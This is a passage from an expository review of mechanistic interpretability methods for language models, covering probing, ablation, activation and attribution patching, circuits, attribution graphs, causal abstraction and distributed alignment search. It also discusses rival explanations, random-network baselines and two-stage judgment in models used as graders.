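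Across 18 language models, both measures were generally higher on questions with a tempting wrong answer, but change of mind was not generally higher for sentences about gender or for logical arguments. On the questions about capitals, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 favoured the tempting city in its middle layers and the correct city in later layers. GPT-2 favoured the tempting city throughout, while Llama-3.1 405B favoured the correct city throughout.

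Hu and colleagues then tested whether such measures predict people's accuracy, response times, typing and mouse movements on the same questions. They first predicted the human data from the model's final output alone, using three measures: how spread out its probabilities were, how highly it ranked the right answer, and how far it scored that answer above the wrong one. Adding a layer-by-layer measure improved the predictions in many comparisons, including some with two vision models. For the larger vision model, adding the total uncertainty across layers significantly improved predictions of human accuracy in 94% of tests and of response time in 71%.

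The gains were uneven, though, and many individual measures explained almost none of the variation between human responses. On logical arguments, a measure from Llama-2 7B improved predictions of human accuracy, but no measure from Llama-2 13B did. Hu and colleagues cautiously interpret the overall result as a hint that the same features make a question easy or hard for both people and models. That could be true even if people and models process the question very differently.

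A later study of reading gives a better idea of how large such effects are. In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) gave each word a "resolution depth", the average depth at which the model's probability for that word changes, weighted by the size of each change. They used ten models and 81,957 words from eight sets of reading data. People read late-resolving words more slowly than equally unpredictable words that resolved early. In the pooled data, adding depth to the final-layer measures and the best single layer improved predictions by about a third as much as adding the model's uncertainty about the next word. When they treated the eight datasets as a sample of possible datasets, the average gain was small and not statistically significant (*p* = .37).

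Comparisons between layers also depend on the tool used to read them. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) found a different pattern across layers than earlier logit-lens work did, but cautions that part of the difference may be due to what a linear decoder can extract.

### Why a readable property may go unused

A state can hold information that no later component uses. For example, after the last layer of a language model, information in the stream at the position of "cm" cannot influence an answer produced at the end of the prompt, because no attention heads remain to carry it there. A probe might still recover that information with perfect accuracy.

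*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this pattern in vision models that count objects. In the final layers, a probe could recover the count from the states of the image patches containing the objects, but replacing those states hardly affected the answer. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count poorly from the same patches, but replacing their states changed the answer. Using probe accuracy to locate the counting mechanism would therefore have led to the wrong layers.

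A probe can also pick up a mixture of properties, only some of which affect the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, which they had told to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks a state into a few active "features" out of thousands. They ranked the features by how strongly the probe weighted them, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

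Removing 16 of the features common to both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The larger effect of the shared features is expected, since Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their influence on the answer. The low figure for the probe-only features is more informative, because removing them moved the probe's reading about five times as far as removing the shared features did. Removing the shared features did not make the model more truthful, since almost all the flips went from "True" to "False" regardless of which was correct.

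### Ablation

Researchers ablate a component by fixing its output at zero or at its average, then measuring how much the model's performance drops on a set of prompts. A drop is evidence that the model needs the component for those prompts, but its size can depend on the replacement value. If the output usually stays near 5, later layers have never received a zero there, and performance may drop because the input is unusual. Using the average removes only the variation between prompts.

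Large ablations need a control for general damage. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, zeroed one attention head and nine layers of neurons that Qwen2.5-7B used in rating and classifying texts. This lowered accuracy on a set of clinical questions from 78% to 48%, but zeroing equally large random sets lowered it to about 20%. The components mattered less for the clinical questions than randomly chosen ones did, so the drop to 48% doesn't show that they hold medical knowledge.

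Researchers can also ablate a single direction in the stream. Amnesic probing trains a probe, takes its direction *w*, and removes that direction from the state:

*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* · *w*) / (*w* · *w*)) *w*

If performance falls, the model was probably using something in that direction. If it doesn't, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, or another component may compensate.

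### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a state with one that the model produced on a different prompt. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. For example, the "clean" prompt might give two lengths, A (110 cm) and B (1.2 m), and ask for the letter of the longer one. The "corrupted" prompt is identical except that B is 1.2 cm. *M* is the model's score for "B" minus its score for "A". In this example, which uses invented numbers, *M* is 2.0 on the clean prompt and −3.0 on the corrupted one.

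The researcher runs the clean prompt and stores the output of every component. Then the researcher runs the corrupted prompt again and again, each time replacing one component's output with its stored clean value and letting later layers recompute. The result is the share of the gap that each replacement closes:

share recovered = (*M* patched − *M* corrupted) / (*M* clean − *M* corrupted)

| Clean output placed in the corrupted run | *M* (invented) | Share recovered |
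|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | 0% |
| Head 1 | 0.5 | 70% |
| Head 2 | −2.5 | 10% |
| Neuron layer 3 | −1.0 | 40% |
| All components | 2.0 | 100% |

Head 1's clean output is enough to change the answer from A to B, so it must carry something that depends on B's unit. We can't learn anything from the experiment about how the model handles "110", because both prompts contain it and its stored values are the same in both. The three components' shares add up to 120% because part of head 1's effect passes through neuron layer 3 and is counted in both rows.

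The result of a patch can also depend on its direction. If either of two heads can produce answer B by itself, copying one head's clean output into the corrupted run restores the answer, so both heads look important. Copying one head's corrupted output into the clean run changes nothing, because the other head still produces B, so neither looks important. The first experiment tests whether a component is sufficient in a given setting, and the second tests whether it is necessary.

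### The gradient approximation

A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads needs 1,024 extra runs to patch each head once, and many more to patch each token position separately. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together. It takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that also underlies training, which gives the slope of *M* with respect to every internal number. The estimated effect of a patch is

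slope · (clean state − corrupted state)

Suppose head 1's output consists of two numbers, (1, 0) on the corrupted prompt and (3, 1) on the clean one, with slopes of 1.2 and 0.3. The estimate is 2 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.3 = 2.7. The real patch in the table raised *M* by 3.5. The estimate is too low because it is calculated as if the slopes stayed constant as the state changes.

Attribution patching makes its worst errors on neurons that are switched off on the corrupted prompt. Their slope may be zero there, so the method predicts no effect, even if the patch would switch them on and change the answer. To reduce this error, some versions average the slopes at several points between the two states. Attribution patching is mainly useful for drawing up a shortlist of components to check with ordinary patching.

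### Patching a single connection

In the example, head 1 might affect the answer directly, through neuron layer 3, or both. Path patching separates these routes. The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can replace one term in a single component's input without changing any other component's input.

Suppose that giving only neuron layer 3 the clean version of head 1's output raises *M* from −3.0 to −1.5. That connection then accounts for 30% of the gap. If changing only head 1's direct contribution to the final scores raises *M* from −3.0 to −1.0, the direct route accounts for another 40%. Here the two shares add up to head 1's total of 70%, though in real networks they may not.

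### Assembling a circuit

A circuit is the set of connections left after researchers discard those that make little difference. One automated method, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each connection's value with the one from the corrupted prompt and deletes the connection if *M* changes by less than a set threshold. A faster method ranks all connections by their estimated effect and keeps, for example, the top 100 or 200. A third method uses training to find a small set of connections that preserves the behaviour.

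To test the result, researchers keep the circuit working normally and give every other connection its corrupted value. They then calculate

faithfulness = (*M*(circuit) − *M*(empty)) / (*M*(full) − *M*(empty))

where "full" is the untouched model on the clean prompt and "empty" is the same model with every connection corrupted. If the circuit in the example reaches *M* = 1.0, its faithfulness is (1.0 + 3.0) / (2.0 + 3.0) = 0.8. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that normally push the other way, and it becomes unstable when the full and empty models score nearly the same.

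Feldhus and colleagues used this kind of test on judgments. Their *M* was the expected rating, which is the average of the ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by their probabilities. They traced circuits for five models on five tasks, and in 21 of the 25 cases, 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference between the two prompts. Such high recovery is unusual for such sparse circuits. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. For Gemma-3-27B comparing the quality of responses, five connections were enough, while random connections recovered almost nothing. For Gemma-3-12B, the method failed almost completely on the same comparison task and on restaurant-style reviews from Yelp.

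High faithfulness shows that the circuit can reproduce most of the model's behavior when the rest of the network behaves as it would on the corrupted prompt, but other circuits might be able to do the same. A list of connections becomes a process explanation only once researchers work out what each part does. The best-understood example is a circuit that continues repeated text, where researchers can state and test what every connection does. After the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. One attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds a record that B came before it. A second head, at the final B, attends to the position with that record and raises C's score.

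### Attribution graphs

A whole layer of neurons is hard to describe in such terms because it contains thousands of neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated patterns. Attribution graphs replace the neurons with simpler parts. Researchers first train a transcoder, a separate network that receives the same input as a layer of neurons and learns to reproduce the layer's output from a few active features. Each feature responds to a pattern and adds a fixed vector to the stream in its own layer. In the cross-layer version, it also adds fixed vectors in later layers. Researchers then substitute the transcoders for the neurons to get the replacement model.

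The researcher then runs a single prompt and draws a graph of the active features. The strength of a link from feature *s* to feature *t* is roughly

activation of *s* × effect of one unit of *s* on the input to *t*

The method makes this effect a fixed number by holding each head's attention weights at the values they had on the prompt and counting only influence that doesn't pass through another feature. If a feature for centimetres has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the input of a "small length" feature, the link has a strength of 0.8. Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph for a comparison of lengths could show what a head carries from "cm" to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to "cm".

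The transcoders also never reproduce the neurons exactly. Ameisen and colleagues, who developed the method in 2025, add the missing part back at each layer as an "error node", so that the replacement model gives the same output as the original on that prompt. An error node has links to later features but none from earlier ones, so the computation behind it stays unexplained. If much of the answer comes from error nodes, the chain of features may be a minor part of the process.

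In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used the graphs to study how Gemma-2-2B completes 100 simple prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Labelling one graph by hand can take one to two hours, so they had another language model describe the features and group them by meaning. It found a group for the intermediate step (Texas in the Dallas example) in 97 of the 100 graphs. Switching off these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their strength raised it. This test matters more than the labels because it was done on the model itself and did not rely on anyone's reading of the graph. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about.

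### Causal abstraction

Patching can show that a state matters without showing what it stands for. Causal abstraction starts from a definite hypothesis and tests whether the network behaves as that hypothesis predicts when its parts change. The hypothesis takes the form of a small high-level model. For the length question, it might be:

*L* = first length in metres; *R* = second length in metres; answer "first" if *L* > *R*, otherwise "second"

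The researcher next proposes an alignment, for example that *L* corresponds to the residual stream at the first unit's position after layer 12. To test it, the researcher uses two inputs, a base, "110 cm or 1.2 m", and a source that begins with "3 m". When the high-level model runs on the base with the source's value of *L*, it compares 3.00 with 1.20, so its answer changes from "second" to "first". The researcher then runs the network on the base, replacing the state at the aligned location with the one stored from the source. The hypothesis passes this test if the network's answer also changes to "first".

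How much a swap can prove depends on the source. If the aligned state carried only the number, the swap would turn "110 cm" into "3 cm", and the network would still answer "second". A source beginning with "300 cm" would not reveal this fault, because swapping the number and swapping the length would both lead to "first".

Researchers repeat the swap on many pairs and report how often the network's answer matches the high-level model's prediction, a figure called interchange intervention accuracy. Even a state with no effect on the answer would match the prediction on every swap that should leave the answer unchanged, so the swaps that should change it deserve separate attention. If the match holds for every variable and every swap, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice the match is partial and covers only the kinds of input the researchers tried.

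### Distributed alignment search

The entire state at one position may hold the number, the unit and much else, so swapping all of it would not distinguish a network that had converted the number and unit from one that kept them separate. Researchers need to swap only the part that represents *L*, but that part seldom corresponds to a particular set of neurons.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues developed, learns where it is. The method describes each state with a rotated set of axes and assigns the first *k* of them to the variable. For each pair of inputs, it takes the base state, replaces its coordinates on those *k* axes with the source's, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish. In symbols, where *Q* is the rotation and *P* keeps the first *k* coordinates and sets the rest to zero:

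*h*new = *h*base + *Q*ᵀ*PQ*(*h*source − *h*base)

Training adjusts *Q* so that the network gives the answer the high-level model predicts for the swap, while the network's weights stay fixed. The output is a set of directions and their accuracy on new pairs.

The earlier example, in which a state holds the logarithms of a number and its unit, shows how this works with *k* = 1. For "110 cm" the state is (2.04, −2.00), and for "3 m" it is (0.48, 0). An axis halfway between the two original axes measures the sum of the logarithms, and so the length. Swapping only along that axis turns the base state into (2.26, −1.78). These values no longer match a real number or unit, but they add up to 0.48, the logarithm of 3 metres. If later components respond only to the sum, the network will treat the first length as 3 metres. The search has then found a direction that works as length, even if no component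 had added the two logarithms beforehand.

Researchers have to restrict which mappings the search for an alignment can use. Sutter and colleagues (2025) found that a sufficiently flexible mapping can align even an untrained, random network with a chosen high-level model. Rotations are much more restricted, so an alignment found with them is stronger evidence, though several alignments may still pass. Researchers can also check an alignment by applying it to new cases. Feldhus and colleagues used a variant that also learns how many directions it needs, and found a single direction for judgment in one attention head of Gemma-3-12B. When they pushed the head's output along this direction, the model's similarity rating for one pair of sentences rose from 3 to 4 out of 5.

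## Choosing between rival explanations of the same judgment

More than one explanation can fit a model's answers, and the same is true of the results of tests inside the model. Researchers therefore need to compare specific rival explanations on cases where their predictions differ. The study of how models compare lengths is a useful example because its rival explanations are short formulas tested on the same data.

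### Comparing lengths and masses

Sasaki and colleagues tested five base models, which had only learned to continue text, and two that had also gone through post-training. The models come from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families and have 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models compared metric lengths, imperial lengths, metric masses, and lengths and masses that mixed the two systems, with numbers from 0.001 to just under 10,000.

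The study measures how close a comparison is by its quantity margin:

margin = log₁₀ *r*₁ − log₁₀ *r*₂ + log₁₀ *s*₁ − log₁₀ *s*₂

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two numbers, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the sizes of their units, in metres for lengths. For 110 cm against 1.2 m, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 + (−2) − 0, or about −0.04. It is negative because the second length is larger, and near zero because the two are close. A margin of 1 means the first quantity is ten times the second, and a margin of 0.2 means it is about 1.6 times the second.

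Accuracy fell as the margin approached zero. In one set of results, it was 100% when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, 87–88% when the ratio was between about 1.6 and 3, and 75–79% when the ratio was below 1.6. All seven models showed this decline, and asking for the letter A or B instead of the full quantity made little difference.

The decline alone isn't enough to identify the process, because a model that roughly converted both quantities to metres would also make most of its mistakes on close pairs. To distinguish between the explanations, Sasaki and colleagues fitted surrogate models to each language model's preference for one answer over the other. They tried 34 sets of inputs to the surrogates, fitted each on 20,000 comparisons and tested it on 5,000 others. The table gives the share of variance that some of the surrogates explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Close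 pairs" have margins between −0.2 and 0.2.

| What the surrogate uses | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Each length on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact number difference and exact unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Signs of the two differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| The two differences, cut into steps | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| All heuristic cues | 0.886 | 0.687 |

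The exact number and unit differences did barely better than the true margin, which is their sum. The large improvement came from making the differences coarser. The sign surrogate uses only which number is larger and which unit is larger, so it treats 110 cm against 1.2 m the same as 130 cm against 1.2 m, although the correct answer changes.

Metric length units differ by a factor of at least ten, so if a close pair has two different units, the larger number must go with the smaller unit. Given the signs, the surrogate can then predict only a fixed lean towards one cue or the other. If both lengths use the same unit, the sign of the number difference gives the correct answer. A score of 0.763 therefore means that a fixed lean, plus correct comparisons within a unit, accounts for most of the variation in the model's preferences on close pairs.

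The comparison was not entirely fair to the true margin, because its surrogate was a straight line, which predicts almost no preference when the margin is close to zero. A model that converted perfectly and always answered confidently would switch from one answer to the other at zero, and a straight line would describe it badly. The proper rival is a thresholded margin, which takes one value above zero and another below, but it was not among the 34 sets.

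Sasaki and colleagues ran two similar tests. In one, they passed each input through an S-shaped curve. The true margin then explained 0.827 of the variance on all pairs, slightly more than the number and unit differences did (0.816), but on close pairs it explained only 0.091, against 0.731 for the differences. In the other, they replaced the straight line with a small neural network, and on close pairs the true margin explained 0.356 and the differences 0.736. They chose the steepness of the S-curve by its overall fit, so it may have been too gentle near zero. But the accuracy figures suggest that a sharp step would also have explained less than the differences did. If a model picks the right answer on 77% of close pairs, a step at zero explains about 0.29 of the variance in its choices. The figure for strength of preference could differ, but it would have to be far higher to reach 0.76.

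The signs also beat the true margin on close pairs of imperial lengths (0.710 against 0.021), metric masses (0.723 against 0.016) and mixed masses (0.635 against 0.010). They failed on mixed metric and imperial lengths, where they scored −0.060, slightly worse than always predicting the average, while the step version scored 0.303. A likely reason is that a metre is only 9% longer than a yard, so knowing which unit is larger is little help with such a pair. Even on metric lengths, cruder surrogates that used first digits or digit counts in place of the number difference explained at most 0.186 of the variance on close pairs.

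### Swapping the cues inside the model

Surrogates describe the model's answers, so Sasaki and colleagues also tested its internal states. They used distributed alignment search to find one set of directions for the number difference and another for the unit difference, at the last token of the second quantity. They then replaced the components along both sets of directions with values from other prompts. Suppose the number difference comes from "300 cm or 2 m" (2.18) and the unit difference from "5 mm or 4 cm" (−1). The sum is 1.18, so the hypothesis predicts that the model will choose the first quantity, whatever the original prompt was.

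Half of the swaps should have changed the answer, so guessing would match the prediction 50% of the time. The table shows the average match at three layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, with every hypothesis tested on the same prompts and target answers.

| What the swap replaces | Match with prediction |
|---|---|
| Number difference and unit difference | 89.1% |
| First length and second length, each converted | 80.8% |
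| Number difference and the two separate units | 80.5% |
| The two numbers and the two units, all separate | 77.7% |

Two controls confirmed that the learned directions mattered. The match fell to about 50% when the researchers put each source value into the other variable's directions or used random directions. The ranking in the table held across models, unit systems and numbers of directions.

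The converted lengths still matched in four swaps out of five, so the result is a matter of degree. Sasaki and colleagues also picked the token position where swaps of their preferred variables worked best, which may have helped those variables a little. More importantly, the prediction comes from adding the two exact differences, which is the graded vote described at the start and always gives the right answer. The swaps therefore support separate number and unit differences over converted lengths, but they don't show that the model uses only coarse versions of those differences.

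A more targeted swap could test whether the model adds the exact differences or uses only their signs. For 110 cm against 1.2 m, the number difference is 1.96 and the unit difference is −2. If the model adds the exact differences, replacing 1.96 with 2.18 should change its answer to 110 cm. If it uses only their signs, its answer should stay the same, because 1.96 and 2.18 are both positive.

Sasaki and colleagues say that heuristics fit better than the alternatives they tried, but that their methods don't identify the model's algorithm, and that exact and heuristic computation may coexist in one model. The accuracy figures are consistent with such a mix. A model with a fixed lean would be right on about half of the close pairs with different units, so it could reach 77% overall only if more than half of all close pairs shared a unit. If fewer did, something in the model must respond to the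 true margin.

The finding also concerns short answers, whereas Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning first, often converts the units explicitly. When asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it wrote that the first was 45.97 mm and chose the second.

### One task, two algorithms

Different models can also learn different processes for the same task. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to track three or five objects through a series of rearrangements and report their order after each one. They used a million sequences of 100 rearrangements each and kept a tenth of the sequences for analysis.

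Before looking inside the models, a researcher can work out what each possible algorithm would leave behind. Li and colleagues compared four:

| Algorithm | How it works | What a probe should find |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one more move in each layer | Each layer adds one move to the longest sequence whose result is readable |
| Parallel | Computes every result within a fixed number of layers | All results become readable at the same depth |
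| Associative | Combines neighbouring moves, then neighbouring pairs, and so on | The longest readable sequence doubles with each layer |
| Parity-associative | Works out parity first, then combines moves for the rest | Parity is readable early, while the full order appears by doubling |

The parity of an order is whether reaching it takes an odd or an even number of two-object swaps. Three objects have six possible orders, three odd and three even, so knowing the parity rules out half of them. Parity is easy to compute because it depends only on the number of odd moves.

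The sequential algorithm needs 100 layers for 100 moves, but the main model, Pythia-160M, has 12. The associative algorithm needs seven, because seven doublings cover 128 moves. The two algorithms would also produce different results under patching. Li and colleagues changed the first move, then restored the original states over a growing stretch of the sequence.

Some of the trained models matched the associative predictions, and the rest matched the parity-associative ones. For each model, probing and patching gave the same result. Sometimes two models whose training differed only in the order of the data ended up in different groups. The GPT-2 models were split roughly evenly between the two groups.

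The two groups also made different mistakes. Both were accurate up to about the length they had trained on, then got worse abruptly. Associative models began getting parity and full order wrong at the same length. Parity-associative models generally failed at shorter lengths, and they still got the parity right on sequences where they got the order wrong. A tester who used only sequences of familiar length could have missed this difference. In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Li attributes the weaker performance on long sequences to over-reliance on heuristics.

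Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned. When they first trained pretrained Pythia models to predict parity alone, the models consistently went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm instead of the associative one. This is evidence that the two groups really do differ in processing, because the change in training produced the predicted signs inside the model.

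The evidence is still indirect. Li and colleagues note that a model using an algorithm must show the signs that algorithm predicts, but that these signs don't prove the model uses it. A fifth algorithm that isn't on their list could produce the same signs. The parity-associative account also doesn't specify exactly how the models compute the part of the answer that parity leaves open. The models were small, and the researchers had trained them specifically for this task.

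### Many explanations of one network

Even within a single network, several explanations can pass the standard tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could in principle determine its value uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

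Next they looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a chain of logic gates. Suppose a neuron's value is the sum of its two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. The neuron computes OR if an analyst counts values of 1 and above as "on", and AND if only 2 counts as "on". Both readings match what the neuron does, and each affects how the analyst can read the neurons after it. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000.

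Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and searched for matching neurons, as distributed alignment search does. They wrote down two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looked for neurons that matched the steps of each. Both algorithms passed every swap, in a total of 159 different places. The causal tests therefore supported both algorithms, although a researcher might have taken them as proof of one.

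The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

These are toy networks, and a task with four possible inputs constrains an explanation far less than ordinary language does. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) offers some evidence from pretrained language models of three families, testing every subset of selected groups of neurons on ordinary questions. Alternative groups that were also sufficient were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. The problem is therefore not confined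 to toy networks, but it may be less severe for clear-cut judgments.

Another reply is that some differences between rival explanations don't matter. Two circuits may carry out the same algorithm with different neurons, so *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats an interpretation as something that a set of circuits can share. This resolves cases where the explanations differ only in which neurons they identify, but it doesn't help choose between two different algorithms that both pass the tests.

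Explanations that predict a model equally well on familiar inputs can make different predictions for longer ones, as the two state-tracking algorithms do. This limits the pragmatist view that an explanation only needs to predict the model and help people control it, which Méloux and colleagues accept as reasonable.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always leave a single candidate either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two components, A and B, which both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either component is 1, so the network still works if one of them is removed. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B are therefore equally faithful and simple, and both are incomplete.

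A better-chosen intervention settles which circuit is right. If the network is given an input of 0 and A is set to 1, the output becomes 1, but a circuit that contains only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit that contains both. The way to choose between named rivals is to intervene where they predict different outputs, instead of repeatedly checking that one favoured circuit works. In a large network, such an intervention can be hard to find because backup components may become active only in some contexts.

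### Alignment maps that fit almost anything

Causal abstraction requires a map from the network's internal states to the variables of a hypothesis. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, under fairly weak assumptions, that if researchers place no limit on this map, the method can match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves the same task.

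The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with lengths. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network converts the first length to metres and stores the result as *L*.

1. Each prompt leaves a slightly different state in the network, so the state is enough to identify the prompt. A complicated map can therefore work out *L* for itself, even if the network never did.
2. A swap combines *L* from one prompt with everything else from another. The map has to turn this combination back into a network state.
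3. For every possible answer, some state leads the later layers to give it. The map can send the combination to a state that leads to whichever answer the hypothesis predicts.

The swap then succeeds every time, but this is due to the map. The formal proof also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text, and that the network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

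Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can find such maps in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their hypothesis had one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, the hypothesis perfectly matched models with random weights at every size, even though those models couldn't do the task at all.

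The choice of map can also change conclusions about where a network stores a variable. In a small network that judged whether two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal, rotations found the expected variables easily in the early layers but much less well in the third layer. With a flexible map, this difference disappeared.

The usual remedy is to restrict the map to rotations, which helps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the match under rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy during training, as expected if the method detects something real. But Sutter and colleagues point out that the match rate sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even rotations may learn part of the task. The restriction also assumes that the network stores the relevant information along straight directions. If it doesn't, a rotation will miss a real variable, and a more flexible map may find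 one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and don't claim to have solved it.

A fair criticism of a map like the one in the proof is that it has memorised the data. Testing on new inputs should expose this, but only if they differ from the training data in whatever the map could have memorised. The flexible maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but the match was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that had not appeared in training. A random split into training and test data would not have revealed the problem. Researchers should likewise test a map fitted to mm, cm and m on pairs in km before concluding that it has found length.

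### Explanations of untrained networks

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis seemed to show brain activity related to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

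A network with random weights can serve the same purpose as the dead salmon, because it has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 film reviews through BERT, an older language model, with its weights randomised. Some internal measurements correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests removes the chance correlations, but a probe can also succeed because the information is already in the input. Reviews that contain "awful" differ from reviews that contain "wonderful" before the network processes them. Layers with random weights scramble this information without destroying all of it, so a probe can still recover some. A probe that does better than guessing therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the network has learned to compute anything from it.

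The proposed control is to repeat the whole analysis on many randomised copies of the network and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If 3 of 100 copies score as well as the trained network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 copies are enough for a *p* below 0.05 if none of them scores as well.

This comparison changed the results of three probing experiments. For film reviews, every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies. The third experiment used the states of Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places. The vectors for the place names already explained about 45% of the variance before the first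 layer. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end, and the trained network's final layers did clearly better than that, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what its input vectors contained.

If a probe fails the test, its score is not evidence that the layer computes information about parts of speech. The layer may still contain that information, because much of it is already in the words.

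The paper argues that many fixes for faulty methods, such as limiting a probe's capacity and comparing results with random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case, and that naming them as such makes them easier to apply consistently. This is its answer to researchers who may prefer to fix each method separately instead of adding a general test. It also concedes that random networks are a weak baseline, because an explanation can easily outperform them and still be worse than a rival explanation of the same trained network. Researchers can use finer controls, such as reinitialising a single block of layers to test whether that block matters, or using a partly trained model to test whether the pattern appears before the model can do the task.

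The length study used a different control, random directions in a trained network. It still lacks a control that trains new directions on a randomised copy of Qwen3-4B-Base and measures how often swaps succeed. This control should cover all four hypotheses, to show whether the 89.1% for separate differences and the 80.8% for converted lengths exceed their own baselines by the same amount. If separate differences also score higher in the randomised copy, part of their lead comes from the search method.

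## How forming a judgment differs from giving the answer

A process explanation can divide a judgment into two stages, in which the model first represents what it is judging and then turns that representation into an answer. If the stages are separate, a bad answer can come from a bad representation or from poor use of a good one, and the two faults need different repairs.

Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Feldhus and colleagues use this pair to illustrate a common complaint that when language models grade text, their verdicts depend on the answer format. One pair doesn't prove much, because a judge who counts only 4 and 5 as "similar" would give both answers. Still, the model may have formed a single judgment of the descriptions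 and lost part of it when producing one of the answers.

### Brunswik's lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to looking through a lens. A judge usually can't observe the fact in question, such as whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and has to rely on cues, such as word length. A cue's validity is its correlation with the fact, and its utilisation is its correlation with the judgments. Judgments can be poor even when the cues are informative, if the judge ignores them or takes them as evidence for the wrong answer.

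To measure this, an analyst fits two weighted sums to the same cues, one to predict the fact and one to predict the judgments. The lens model equation then breaks down the correlation between judgments and facts, *r*ₐ:

*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*R*ₑ is the correlation between the first sum's predictions and the facts, and *R*ₛ is the correlation between the second sum's predictions and the judgments. *G* is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and *C* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose *R*ₑ is .8, *R*ₛ is .9 and *C* is zero. The judgments then correlate .36 with the facts if *G* is .5, and −.36 if *G* is −.5. The correlation is negative in the second case because the judge uses the cues consistently but mostly in the wrong direction.

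Researchers have to infer a human judge's utilisation of cues from the judgments, as Hoffman did with his weighted sums. A language model's internal states can be inspected, so *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) splits the judge's side of the lens into two lenses. The first is encoding, where the model combines the cues in a text into internal states, and the second is readout, where it turns those states into an answer. A probe estimates what information the states hold after encoding, and comparing the probe's estimates with the model's answers shows what is lost in readout.

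### A shared evaluator in models used as graders

Feldhus and colleagues looked for the two stages in five models on five tasks. The models had to judge a sentence's grammar, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, how helpful a response is, and how positive a review is. For each task, the researchers wrote one prompt asking for a rating from 1 to 5 and another asking for a category such as "Yes" or "No", then traced a circuit for each prompt. They call the part that both circuits share the "latent evaluator" and the parts that only one circuit uses "task formatters".

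Most of the rating circuits are small (200 connections or fewer are enough in 21 of the 25 cases), but a small circuit does not necessarily have two stages.

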